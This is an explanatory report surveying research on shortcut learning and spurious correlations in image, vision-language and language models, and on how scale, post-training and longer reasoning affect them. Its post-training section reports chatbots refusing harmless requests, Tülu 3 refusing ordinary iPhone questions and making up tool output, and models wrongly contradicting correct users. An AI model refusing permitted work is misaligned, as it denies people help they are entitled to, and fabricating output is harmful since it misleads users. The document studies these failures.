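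Other comparisons in the study show much smaller gaps. DFN-2B, another curated dataset, averaged 62.8%, about the same as the loosely filtered LAION-2B. DataComp-1B, which is filtered, and CommonPool-1B, which is not, both averaged 62.0%, although the DataComp models did far better on ImageNet and CelebA. These averages also mix architectures. Stronger evidence comes from seven sets of models that differed only in their training data. In these sets, curated and larger datasets tended to do better, but the effect varied with the architecture.

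The study covers only zero-shot use of fairly small models on composed images. Fine-tuning may give a different result. Pham and colleagues, for example, found that larger pretrained networks did better on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds. The tested models are also much simpler than models that can discuss a picture.

### Collecting a chatbot's mistakes

UrbanCars tests two features that its designers chose in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for spurious features in GPT-4o's mistakes. The model answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing tests and got 11,225 wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4o which errors a spurious correlation could explain. It selected 1,717, of which human annotators accepted 194. For example, a model might say that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, even though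 the sun is shining.

To confirm each explanation, Yang and colleagues generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) by at least 30 percentage points. The 124 remaining cases make up SpuriVerse. A few may have passed by chance, because a 30-point drop is a difference of three pictures and only one model had to show it.

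The table gives the accuracy of some of the 15 models tested. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same source tests.

| Model | Original SpuriVerse questions | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
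| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the original SpuriVerse questions. This exaggerates the problem, because those questions had all misled GPT-4o already, and other models are likely to make similar mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test, but the best score on them was still only 51.5%. The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but worse on both kinds of SpuriVerse question. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters scored almost the same on the generated pictures.

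Warning the models about spurious features helped somewhat. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the generated pictures from 42.9% to 58.1%.

Fine-tuning helped much more, even with correlations that were absent from the training data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on generated pictures for most of the correlations and tested them on about 25 others. On the original questions for those 25 or so, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and from 41.6% to 80.0% for the smaller Llama model. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points for Qwen2.5 and 17 points for Llama.

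The researchers suggest that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts, but the models may instead have learned a new shortcut, which is to reject the obvious answer. Every training picture contained something prominent that suggested a wrong answer, so this strategy would often have worked, but it would also have caused mistakes on ordinary questions. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data makes the strategy less useful. With the mixture, the Llama model still scored 71.2% on the unseen cases, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 9 points instead of 17. So it probably learned more than to reject the obvious answer, but the remaining drop suggests that some of its accuracy on ordinary questions had depended on shortcuts.

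### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

A model may give a wrong answer about a picture because it failed to perceive a detail, or because it perceived the detail but still answered from prior knowledge. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes using slightly altered pictures of familiar things. They added a leg to birds and mammals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row to a chessboard, then asked models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

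Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.0%, and 2.1% for questions about animal legs. Of all their answers about the altered pictures, 75.7% would have been correct for the familiar, unaltered versions.

Answering from prior knowledge is a sensible strategy for ordinary photographs. Suppose one dog photograph in 10,000 shows five legs and the rest show four, and a model counts legs with 99% accuracy. When it counts five, the odds are still about 100 to 1 that the dog has four. Five would be the more likely answer only if the model counted with more than 99.99% accuracy, compared with 95% in the earlier example of birds and backgrounds. Better perception may therefore do little to improve accuracy on pictures of five-legged dogs, unless the model learns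 that a question about a particular picture calls for counting.

Removing the background helps estimate how much each cause contributes. Accuracy rose from 17.0% to 38.1%, while the share of familiar answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. The models therefore gave about 41 fewer familiar answers per hundred but only about 21 more correct ones, and the other 20 or so became different mistakes. This suggests that prior knowledge had masked many counting errors, and that removing its influence would not make these models reliable.

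Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the image network in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time, while the full model was right 49.7% of the time and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the language model overrides what the image network detects. However, the classifier may also have used a shortcut, because an image generator had edited the five-legged animals and could have left traces. The full model was also bad at counting, since it scored only 65.5% at telling four from five with plain rectangles, where no familiar answer exists.

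The kind of mistake changes with model size. The last column below is 100% minus the other two.

| Model | Correct | Familiar but wrong | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral, 12 billion parameters | 12.2% | 59.0% | 28.9% |
| Pixtral Large, 124 billion | 13.6% | 72.3% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 16.6% | 52.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 13.9% | 67.9% | 18.2% |
| Molmo, 7 billion | 38.4% | 32.8% | 28.8% |
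| Molmo, 72 billion | 36.4% | 23.9% | 39.7% |

In the Pixtral and Qwen families, the larger model made fewer miscellaneous mistakes but gave the familiar answer more often, so its accuracy either barely improved or fell. Vo and colleagues see traces of inverse scaling here, where performance falls as models grow. By contrast, in the Molmo family, which also learned to point at objects in a picture, the larger model gave fewer familiar answers than the smaller one. Both Molmo models were more than twice as accurate as the Pixtral and Qwen models. When the larger Molmo model pointed at the legs before answering, it counted them correctly in 90.1% of cases, so the extra legs were visible enough to count.

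The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Grok 4, both from 2025, averaged 30.7% and 17.7% accuracy. GPT-5 improved unevenly, correctly answering 84.7% of the questions about altered chess positions but only 4.8% of those about animal legs.

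## Shortcuts in language models, from sentence classifiers to chatbots

Text is easier to edit precisely than a photograph, because a researcher can swap two words in a sentence and know exactly which cue has changed. The hypothesis-only test described earlier finds cues within one sentence of a pair. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for a cue that depends on both sentences, which is how many words they share.

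The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" and contains all its words. The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but does not entail the hypothesis. A model that checks only for shared words will answer "entailment" both times.

McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate HANS, a test set of 30,000 such pairs. It covers three versions of the shortcut, which gives the right answer for half of the pairs. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%, and then tested it on HANS.

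| Shortcut | The model assumes that a premise entails | Accuracy where this is right | Accuracy where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from its words | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | any complete clause or phrase inside it | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% in each cell. BERT got none of the pairs right when the subject and object swapped places. Crowd workers also found HANS fairly hard, averaging 76%. But they did about equally well on pairs where the shortcut works (75%) and pairs where it fails (77%), so word overlap probably didn't cause their errors.

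The MultiNLI training set explains much of BERT's failure. It contains 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right for 89% of them. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees that pattern. The other 128 exceptions make up about 6% of the remaining pairs, close to the 5% in Waterbirds.

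BERT could do better on HANS. Other researchers had found that it handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of the test.

Some of that improvement came from new shortcuts. In one experiment, every passive premise in the added data was paired with a hypothesis it did not entail. BERT then got every entailed passive pair wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". It did better on withheld sentences that begin with an adverb such as "probably" or "certainly", getting 84% of the non-entailed pairs and 96% of the entailed ones right.

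### Learning from a few exceptions

Larger pretrained models soon did better on HANS without any added data. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but learned from ten times as much text. They also fine-tuned the models on question pairs from Quora and tested them on PAWS, which consists of pairs of questions with nearly the same words but often different meanings.

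| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, random initial weights | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT base, 110 million parameters | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large, 340 million parameters | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Both a larger network and more pretraining text improved scores on HANS. The scores are averages over the whole test, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%. RoBERTa large scored 77.1%, so if it still got nearly all the entailed pairs right, it got a little over half of the non-entailed pairs right.

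Tu and colleagues suspected that the pretrained models were learning from the few exceptions in MultiNLI. They counted 727 training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it (McCoy and colleagues had evidently used a stricter criterion). To test the idea, they removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those with the most word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. RoBERTa large seemed to do slightly better than the others.

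So pretraining had made the models better at learning from a small number of examples that word overlap is an unreliable cue, but had not taught them this by itself. That improvement fits the earlier finding that larger networks retain more from rare examples. The 6.4% amounts to about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727, so the models had probably also learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

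Learning from exceptions also took longer. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The same model reached 62.5% on HANS in this study, compared with 53.8% in earlier work that used the usual three or four passes. This resembles the simulations in which a network learned an easy shortcut first and the true rule much later.

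Pretraining helped much less on PAWS. The Quora data contain 247 exceptions, pairs of questions with identical words but different meanings, and these were apparently too few. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples like those in each test, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are about twice as long as those in HANS and have more complicated grammar. The number of exceptions a model needs therefore depends on how hard the correct rule is to learn, so a developer can't judge from the count alone whether there are enough.

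### Text from a different source

HANS targets one known shortcut. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested more ordinary changes, such as training a model on short reviews by film critics and testing it on long reviews by the public. They used seven datasets to compare thirteen models, from simple word counts to pretrained transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT.

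The transformers usually lost much less accuracy than the older models. On a test of whether two sentences have similar meanings, the performance of an older type of network fell by more than 35% when the source of the sentences changed, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. BERT trained on MultiNLI pairs from telephone conversations scored 81.4% on new telephone pairs, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

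Model size didn't explain the improvement. Larger versions of BERT and the related model ALBERT lost as much accuracy as smaller ones when the source changed. RoBERTa did better than BERT large, which suggests that its larger and more diverse pretraining data helped. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because one of the older methods used word representations learned from 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion.

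This is compatible with the gains from size that Tu and colleagues found on HANS, because the two tests measure different things. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for all the MultiNLI sources under the same procedure, which McCoy and colleagues suspected makes exceptions to the overlap shortcut rare. If so, the shortcut works about as well for letters as for telephone calls, and a model could rely on it heavily and still lose almost no accuracy between sources, as BERT did.

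Pretrained transformers may also lose their advantage when the data are noisy. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found that the pretrained transformers were less robust to noisy data than the traditional models.

### Later models on the same kinds of test

These results are now mainly of historical interest because BERT is tiny by current standards, but a BERT trained today still fails in the same way. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT base scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. The paper's method searches for shortcuts in the training data and trains the model to rely on them less. This raised accuracy on those HANS pairs to 54.3% and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by about a point, but the results varied widely between training runs.

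GPT-4, released in 2023, mostly avoids the lexical overlap shortcut without any such help. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports its accuracy under four prompting methods. On lexical overlap, it scored at least 94% on both halves of the test. On the subsequence shortcut, it scored only 61% to 74% on one half. It had the most trouble with pairs designed around negation words, getting 50% to 67% of them right, compared with 81% to 86% of ordinary pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did worse on most of the tests and scored as low as 9% on one half of the constituent pairs.

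Newer models can still guess many labels without seeing the whole text. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removes all the nouns or all the verbs from pairs of sentences and measures how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remains. On MultiNLI, where chance is 33.3%, GPT-4o scored 81.5% on complete pairs. Without nouns, it kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy, scoring about 61%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. On ANLI, a harder dataset for the same task, GPT-4o kept 26% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 25%.

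A sentence without nouns should usually be too incomplete to determine what follows from it, so a model that still predicts the label must be using something else. It could be relying on a leftover cue such as a negation, or it could have memorised some of the test pairs, which have been public for years. As with the hypothesis-only test, a model that can guess the label from part of the text may still use all of the text when it is available.

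The scores also depend on whether researchers correct for a model's preference for particular answers. Without nouns, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer for 65% of the pairs, up from 38%. Correcting for this preference reduced the measured loss of accuracy from 28.2 points to 20.9. Mistral Large 3 appears to depend more on nouns than the other two models, since it kept only 36% of its advantage on MultiNLI, but its figures lack this correction.

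### Unintended habits in chatbots

After pretraining a chatbot, developers train it on a collection of smaller datasets, a stage called post-training. One dataset may contain programming problems and another dangerous requests paired with refusals. If the programming problems happen to use unusually formal language, the model may learn to answer formal questions with code.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits in models from late 2025. In the clearest example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5+8=13, and it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently produce the correct sum, but something in the question made it contradict the user.

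Haiku's answers also depended on how the question was worded. Murray and colleagues asked it about 2+5=7 in dozens of phrasings, 20 times each. Haiku always answered no to "Does 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues found no clear rule behind the differences.

To find failures like this automatically, they built a search tool called SURF. A researcher first describes a type of failure in words, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF also has a large stock of short descriptions of prompts, for example that the question is in Russian or asks for a yes-or-no answer. The search then repeats four steps:

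1. Choose up to five descriptions at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
2. Send the prompts to the chatbot under test.
3. Have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
4. Save the worst failures, and make the descriptions behind them more likely to be chosen in the next round.

Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel for each type of failure. The table gives the share of the 75 final results that counted as failures.

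| Model | Unnecessary code | Ignoring distress or other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 91% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 60% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

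SURF keeps the worst cases it can find, so these scores don't measure how often the models fail in normal use. A score of 100% means the search reliably found harmless requests that the model refused, but such requests could still be rare. Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three Claude models, rarely refused harmless requests or wrongly contradicted users, but it produced unnecessary code slightly more often than Haiku.

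The failures persisted, however, when Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts 20 times and collected 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was usually in the tens of percent and only slightly lower than for the original prompts. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives in its own apps, greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

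### Tracing a habit to its source

The companies behind these chatbots do not publish their post-training data, so outsiders cannot check where the habits come from. Tülu 3 is an exception. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made it by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 and released all of the data, including about 940,000 examples of prompts with model answers.

Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, to search these examples. It starts from a bad answer and picks out the feature that makes it bad, such as a long block of code that nobody asked for. It then finds the thousand training answers that best match this feature and checks which feature their prompts most often share with the prompt that caused the bad answer.

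Formal vocabulary was the shared feature behind the unwanted code. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the Tülu 3 data, and 85% of those uses come from a single programming dataset. Another case came from a rule that was too narrow. The data included a few refusals to give technical details about the iPhone 13, and Tülu 3 learned to refuse all sorts of harmless questions about that phone.

Such habits can also lower a model's test scores. One mathematics dataset often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of its answers used a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot access this tool and sometimes makes up the tool's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 wrote code for the tool 50% more often, and its accuracy fell.

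In a separate test, they rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of a dataset that had taught Tülu 3 to give short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was not post-trained on that dataset, showed only a minor change, so the new style hadn't simply made the questions harder.

These links are still correlations, so Murray and colleagues tested the cause directly by changing the training data for one habit, the rejection of true facts. The Tülu 3 data include about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users, partly to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response is that he did not. But Tülu 3 had learned to respond this way to the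 form of the question, so it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

When the researchers trained new models on fewer of these false questions, or on more true ones that the answer accepted, the models rejected fewer true facts. Removing the whole set of 11,000 prompts also reduced rejections of true facts, so the other examples of pushing back had contributed to the problem. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the developers could correct the habit without giving up the behaviour they wanted.

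The result is similar to what Tu and colleagues found for word overlap. A model learned when the cue was misleading if its training data contained enough examples where the cue led to the wrong answer.

### The same data at three sizes

Ai2 released Tülu 3 in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. All three were trained on the same example answers, and their later training was similar, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of how size affects these habits.

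Murray and colleagues chose three correlations from the data. Tülu 3 had learned to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian, to leave out the usual introductory sentence when a prompt contained the phrase "Write a Python function", and to use a particular format for mathematics problems that came with a character's backstory. For each correlation, they added the cue to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the behavior appeared. To test the first, they translated simple English questions into Malay and counted how many more short answers the model gave.

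All three models had learned all three correlations to a significant extent. The smallest was the most consistently affected, but there was no obvious trend with size, and Murray and colleagues conclude that size makes little difference to whether a model learns such features. Three correlations in one family of models are limited evidence, and models of different sizes might differ more on correlations that are harder to learn.

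Size may have helped on HANS but not here because MultiNLI contained exceptions to the shortcut, from which a better model could learn more. If nearly all the Malay examples in the post-training data have short answers, the data gives a larger model no more evidence than a smaller one that the developers would have preferred longer answers. In another pattern from the Tülu 3 data, mathematics problems in two numbered parts came with an answer containing the words "I hope it is correct" 93% of the time, in more than 100,000 examples, so a model that learns the data accurately will reproduce the phrase.

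The habits generally persisted through later stages of training too. After learning from example answers, Tülu 3 was trained on preferences between answers, and then with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some habits became stronger during these stages and others became weaker, and Murray and colleagues could not predict which would do so.

### Do preference methods help?

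Developers can also choose how a model learns from post-training data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad. The study applied each method to Llama 3 models of three sizes, with a spurious feature in either 10% or 90% of the training examples.

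No method was best on every task, and the study found the effect of model size inconclusive, as the accuracies on one instruction-following task illustrate.

| Method | Spurious examples | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10% | 37.4% | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| DPO | 90% | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| KTO | 90% | 45.0% | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| SFT | 90% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

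With DPO, larger models were more accurate at both levels of spurious examples but lost slightly more accuracy at the higher level. With SFT, the largest model did slightly worse than the others, and with KTO the smallest did best. These differences are small enough that some may be due to chance. On another instruction-following task, with 10% spurious examples, the smallest model's accuracy was 34.0% with DPO and the largest model's was 0.3%, while all three models were at zero with SFT. These results don't suggest that a developer could rely on a larger model, or on preference training, to deal with spurious features in the data.

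### Better with false claims, worse with random words

A misleading cue can also come from the prompt. Language models tend to favour words that have already appeared there, even irrelevant ones. This is called contextual entrainment. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how this tendency changes with size in two model families, Cerebras-GPT (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and Pythia (14 million to 12 billion).

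Larger models were less influenced by false claims in the context, and the largest were four times more resistant to them than the smallest. But larger models were more likely to copy arbitrary tokens with no relevant meaning from the context, and the largest were twice as prone to this as the smallest.

Both tendencies followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size multiplies each tendency by its own fixed factor. If the two figures apply to Cerebras-GPT, whose largest model has about 117 times as many parameters as its smallest, a tenfold increase roughly halves the influence of false claims and raises copying by about 40%.

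Kukreja and colleagues conclude that filtering out false claims and copying tokens are separate behaviours. Copying from context is often useful, for example when a name recurs in a document, so it isn't surprising that larger models do it better. The trends may not continue in current chatbots, which are much larger and have been post-trained. But they show how a single robustness score could hide two opposite trends, improving or declining with scale depending on the mix of test questions.

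### More reasoning, different features

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can scale up the length of this reasoning as well as the size of the model. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes the answers worse.

In one task, a model had to use facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level to predict a student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. The data came from public student records. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades, while several other features had little or no connection with grades. The researchers asked the model for different amounts of reasoning and measured the error in its predictions for 500 students.

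| Effect of longer reasoning, without example students | Models |
|---|---|
| Larger errors | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 (in part) |
| Smaller errors | Qwen3-32B |
| No clear trend | Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini, QwQ-32B |

The researchers also checked which features Claude Opus 4's predictions followed. With no reasoning, the model relied mostly on hours of study. As its reasoning got longer, its predictions followed hours of study less closely and sleep and stress more closely. Other models showed similar patterns.

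It's reasonable to expect sleep and stress to affect grades, and without examples a model has no information about how much they matter for these students. So the models' mistake was more a poor guess about the data than a shortcut learned from it. Giving them 8 or 16 students with known grades corrected most of the mistake. Every model made smaller errors, and longer reasoning no longer made much difference except for o3-mini. In their written reasoning, the models looked for the most similar students among the examples and based their predictions on those.

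The effect was also weaker when the models set their own reasoning length. In comparisons of five answers to the same question, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly did worse with longer reasoning. Some of the effect in the first experiment may therefore come from asking a model to keep going after it has a sensible answer.

Irrelevant details caused similar problems in a much simpler task. The prompt contained two objects, such as an apple and an orange, some unrelated statements about probability, and a question about how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. Its written reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own reasoning length on prompts with five distracting statements, its accuracy was 70%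 for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. This gap may exaggerate the harm from longer reasoning, since a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

Longer reasoning doesn't usually lower accuracy. The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. Gema and colleagues also found that accuracy hardly fell with longer reasoning on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. So tasks that are harder for larger models don't necessarily get harder with longer reasoning.

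## Shortcuts that the training objective penalises, ignores or rewards

Larger models relied less on word overlap, which gives the wrong answer for some MultiNLI pairs, but they were about as prone as smaller ones to the habits that Tülu 3 picked up in post-training. Training tends to remove errors that raise the training loss and to produce behaviour that lowers it, whether or not the developers wanted that behaviour. If larger models are simply better at lowering the loss, they should make fewer of these errors and show more of the behaviour that lowers the loss.

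### Two rules, three datasets

We can tell whether the training objective penalises, ignores or rewards a shortcut by comparing the training loss of two rules, one that uses the core feature perfectly and one that uses the shortcut.

- Penalised shortcut: loss of the shortcut rule > loss of the core rule
- Unpenalised shortcut: loss of the shortcut rule = loss of the core rule
- Rewarded shortcut: loss of the shortcut rule < loss of the core rule

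These three labels are this report's own and are not standard in the field. The same shortcut can fall under any of them, depending on the data. Suppose a model must learn to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds using 1,000 photographs, and a rule's errors are the photographs where it disagrees with the training label.

| Training set | Errors of the shape rule | Errors of the background rule | The background is |
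|---|---|---|---|
| 50 birds on unusual backgrounds, with correct labels | 0 | 50 | penalised |
| No birds on unusual backgrounds | 0 | 0 | unpenalised |
| 50 birds on unusual backgrounds, with labels that follow the background | 50 | 0 | rewarded |

A model that follows the background would fail on a waterbird in a forest whether the training objective penalises, ignores or rewards that shortcut. We therefore can't distinguish the three cases by testing on new pictures without also looking at the training data and the objective.

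Parts of this distinction come from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which separated two reasons why language models make false statements. A model may not have learned a task well enough from its training text. GPT-3, for example, answered 14812 when asked to multiply 1241 by 123 (the product is 152,643). A model can also repeat a false claim because people often write it. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer with a high likelihood on the training distribution. They reasoned that larger models should make fewer errors like the one in multiplication but produce more imitative falsehoods.

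Shortcuts that the training objective ignores correspond to what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Something arbitrary, such as the random seed that determines a network's starting weights, then determines which model it returns. The paper contrasts this with structural failures, in which the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature.

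### What each case predicts for larger models

A short calculation gives the predictions. Suppose that unusual backgrounds make up a share λ of the data, all labels are correct, and the model misclassifies a share e of the pictures with unusual backgrounds. Whenever a model misclassifies one of two classes, it has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, which costs a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The average loss L is therefore at least λ × e × ln 2, which means that

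e ≤ L / (λ × ln 2)

If 5% of pictures have unusual backgrounds, a model with a loss of 0.02 could still misclassify up to 58% of those pictures, but with a loss of 0.002 it could misclassify at most 6%. So if larger models bring the loss close to zero, they must get the exceptions right, and a penalised shortcut should fade. The result applies to new pictures only if L is the loss on new pictures from the same source.

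For an unpenalised shortcut, λ is zero and the inequality sets no limit. A model with zero loss might classify every waterbird in a forest correctly, or none. The result depends on which cues are easiest to learn and on what the model learned in pretraining. Size can affect both, so a larger model may do better or worse.

When the training objective rewards a shortcut, the same inequality limits the model's right answers instead of its mistakes. If the labels follow the background, the right answer about the bird counts as a mistake, so e becomes the share of unusual pictures that the model gets right. With a loss of 0.002, that share is at most 6%. Scaling up the model doesn't fix this, and it lowers that share if smaller models still got some of these pictures right because they hadn't fully learned the shortcut.

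The penalty for a shortcut can be so small that it hardly matters. If only one picture in a thousand has an unusual background, a model can misclassify all of those pictures and still have a loss of 0.002. McCoy and colleagues counted only 261 exceptions to the overlap shortcut among roughly 390,000 training pairs in MultiNLI, so the penalty for using it is similarly small.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT large five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version on MultiNLI 20 times. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test, but they differed much more on most of the tests designed to expose shortcuts. Accuracy on the ordinary test was nearly unrelated to accuracy on HANS, one of the shortcut tests, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

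The researchers also fine-tuned the same five versions to judge how similar two sentences are. To measure gender stereotypes, they tested whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. They then compared the results with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, although all were about equally good at the task. The training data evidently did not determine how much a model should rely on gender.

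More scale did not remove this kind of variation in image models. D'Amour and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
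| ImageNet, very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT was far more accurate on every test, but the differences between runs shrank on one of the three shifted tests and grew on the other two. The BiT figures probably understate how much runs can differ, since all 30 runs started from the same pretrained network.

### Where the labels are hard to apply

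Memorisation can turn a penalised shortcut into an unpenalised one. A network that follows the background and memorises the 50 exceptions has almost the same training loss as one that uses shape. The inequality then holds for the training pictures but need not hold for new ones. This is how larger networks could do worse on the rarest groups in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. The prediction that penalised shortcuts fade as models grow therefore assumes that larger models also have lower loss on new data.

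A model may recognise shapes so poorly that relying on the background makes it more accurate, as in the earlier worked example. The background is still a penalised shortcut, because a rule that used shape perfectly would have a lower loss, and a model with better perception can get closer to that rule.

Sometimes, however, the core feature doesn't contain enough information for any model to predict every label correctly. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. A doctor may have used information that isn't in the photograph, so even a perfect reading of the lesion could miss some cases that the ink reveals. The objective therefore rewards reliance on the ink at any model size. One can distinguish this from a weak model's shortcut by asking whether a perfectly skilled observer could determine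 the label from the core feature alone.

Annotators may also have used the shortcut themselves, but only some of the time. Suppose they labelled 30 of the 50 unusual pictures by the background and 20 by the bird. The shape rule makes 30 errors and the background rule makes 20, so the training objective rewards the background shortcut. If the annotators followed the background only when the bird was blurred, a model could reach a lower loss than either rule by doing the same. A larger model might learn this while a smaller one followed the background every time. The larger model would then classify more of the unusual pictures correctly, but it would also reproduce the annotators' mistakes more closely.

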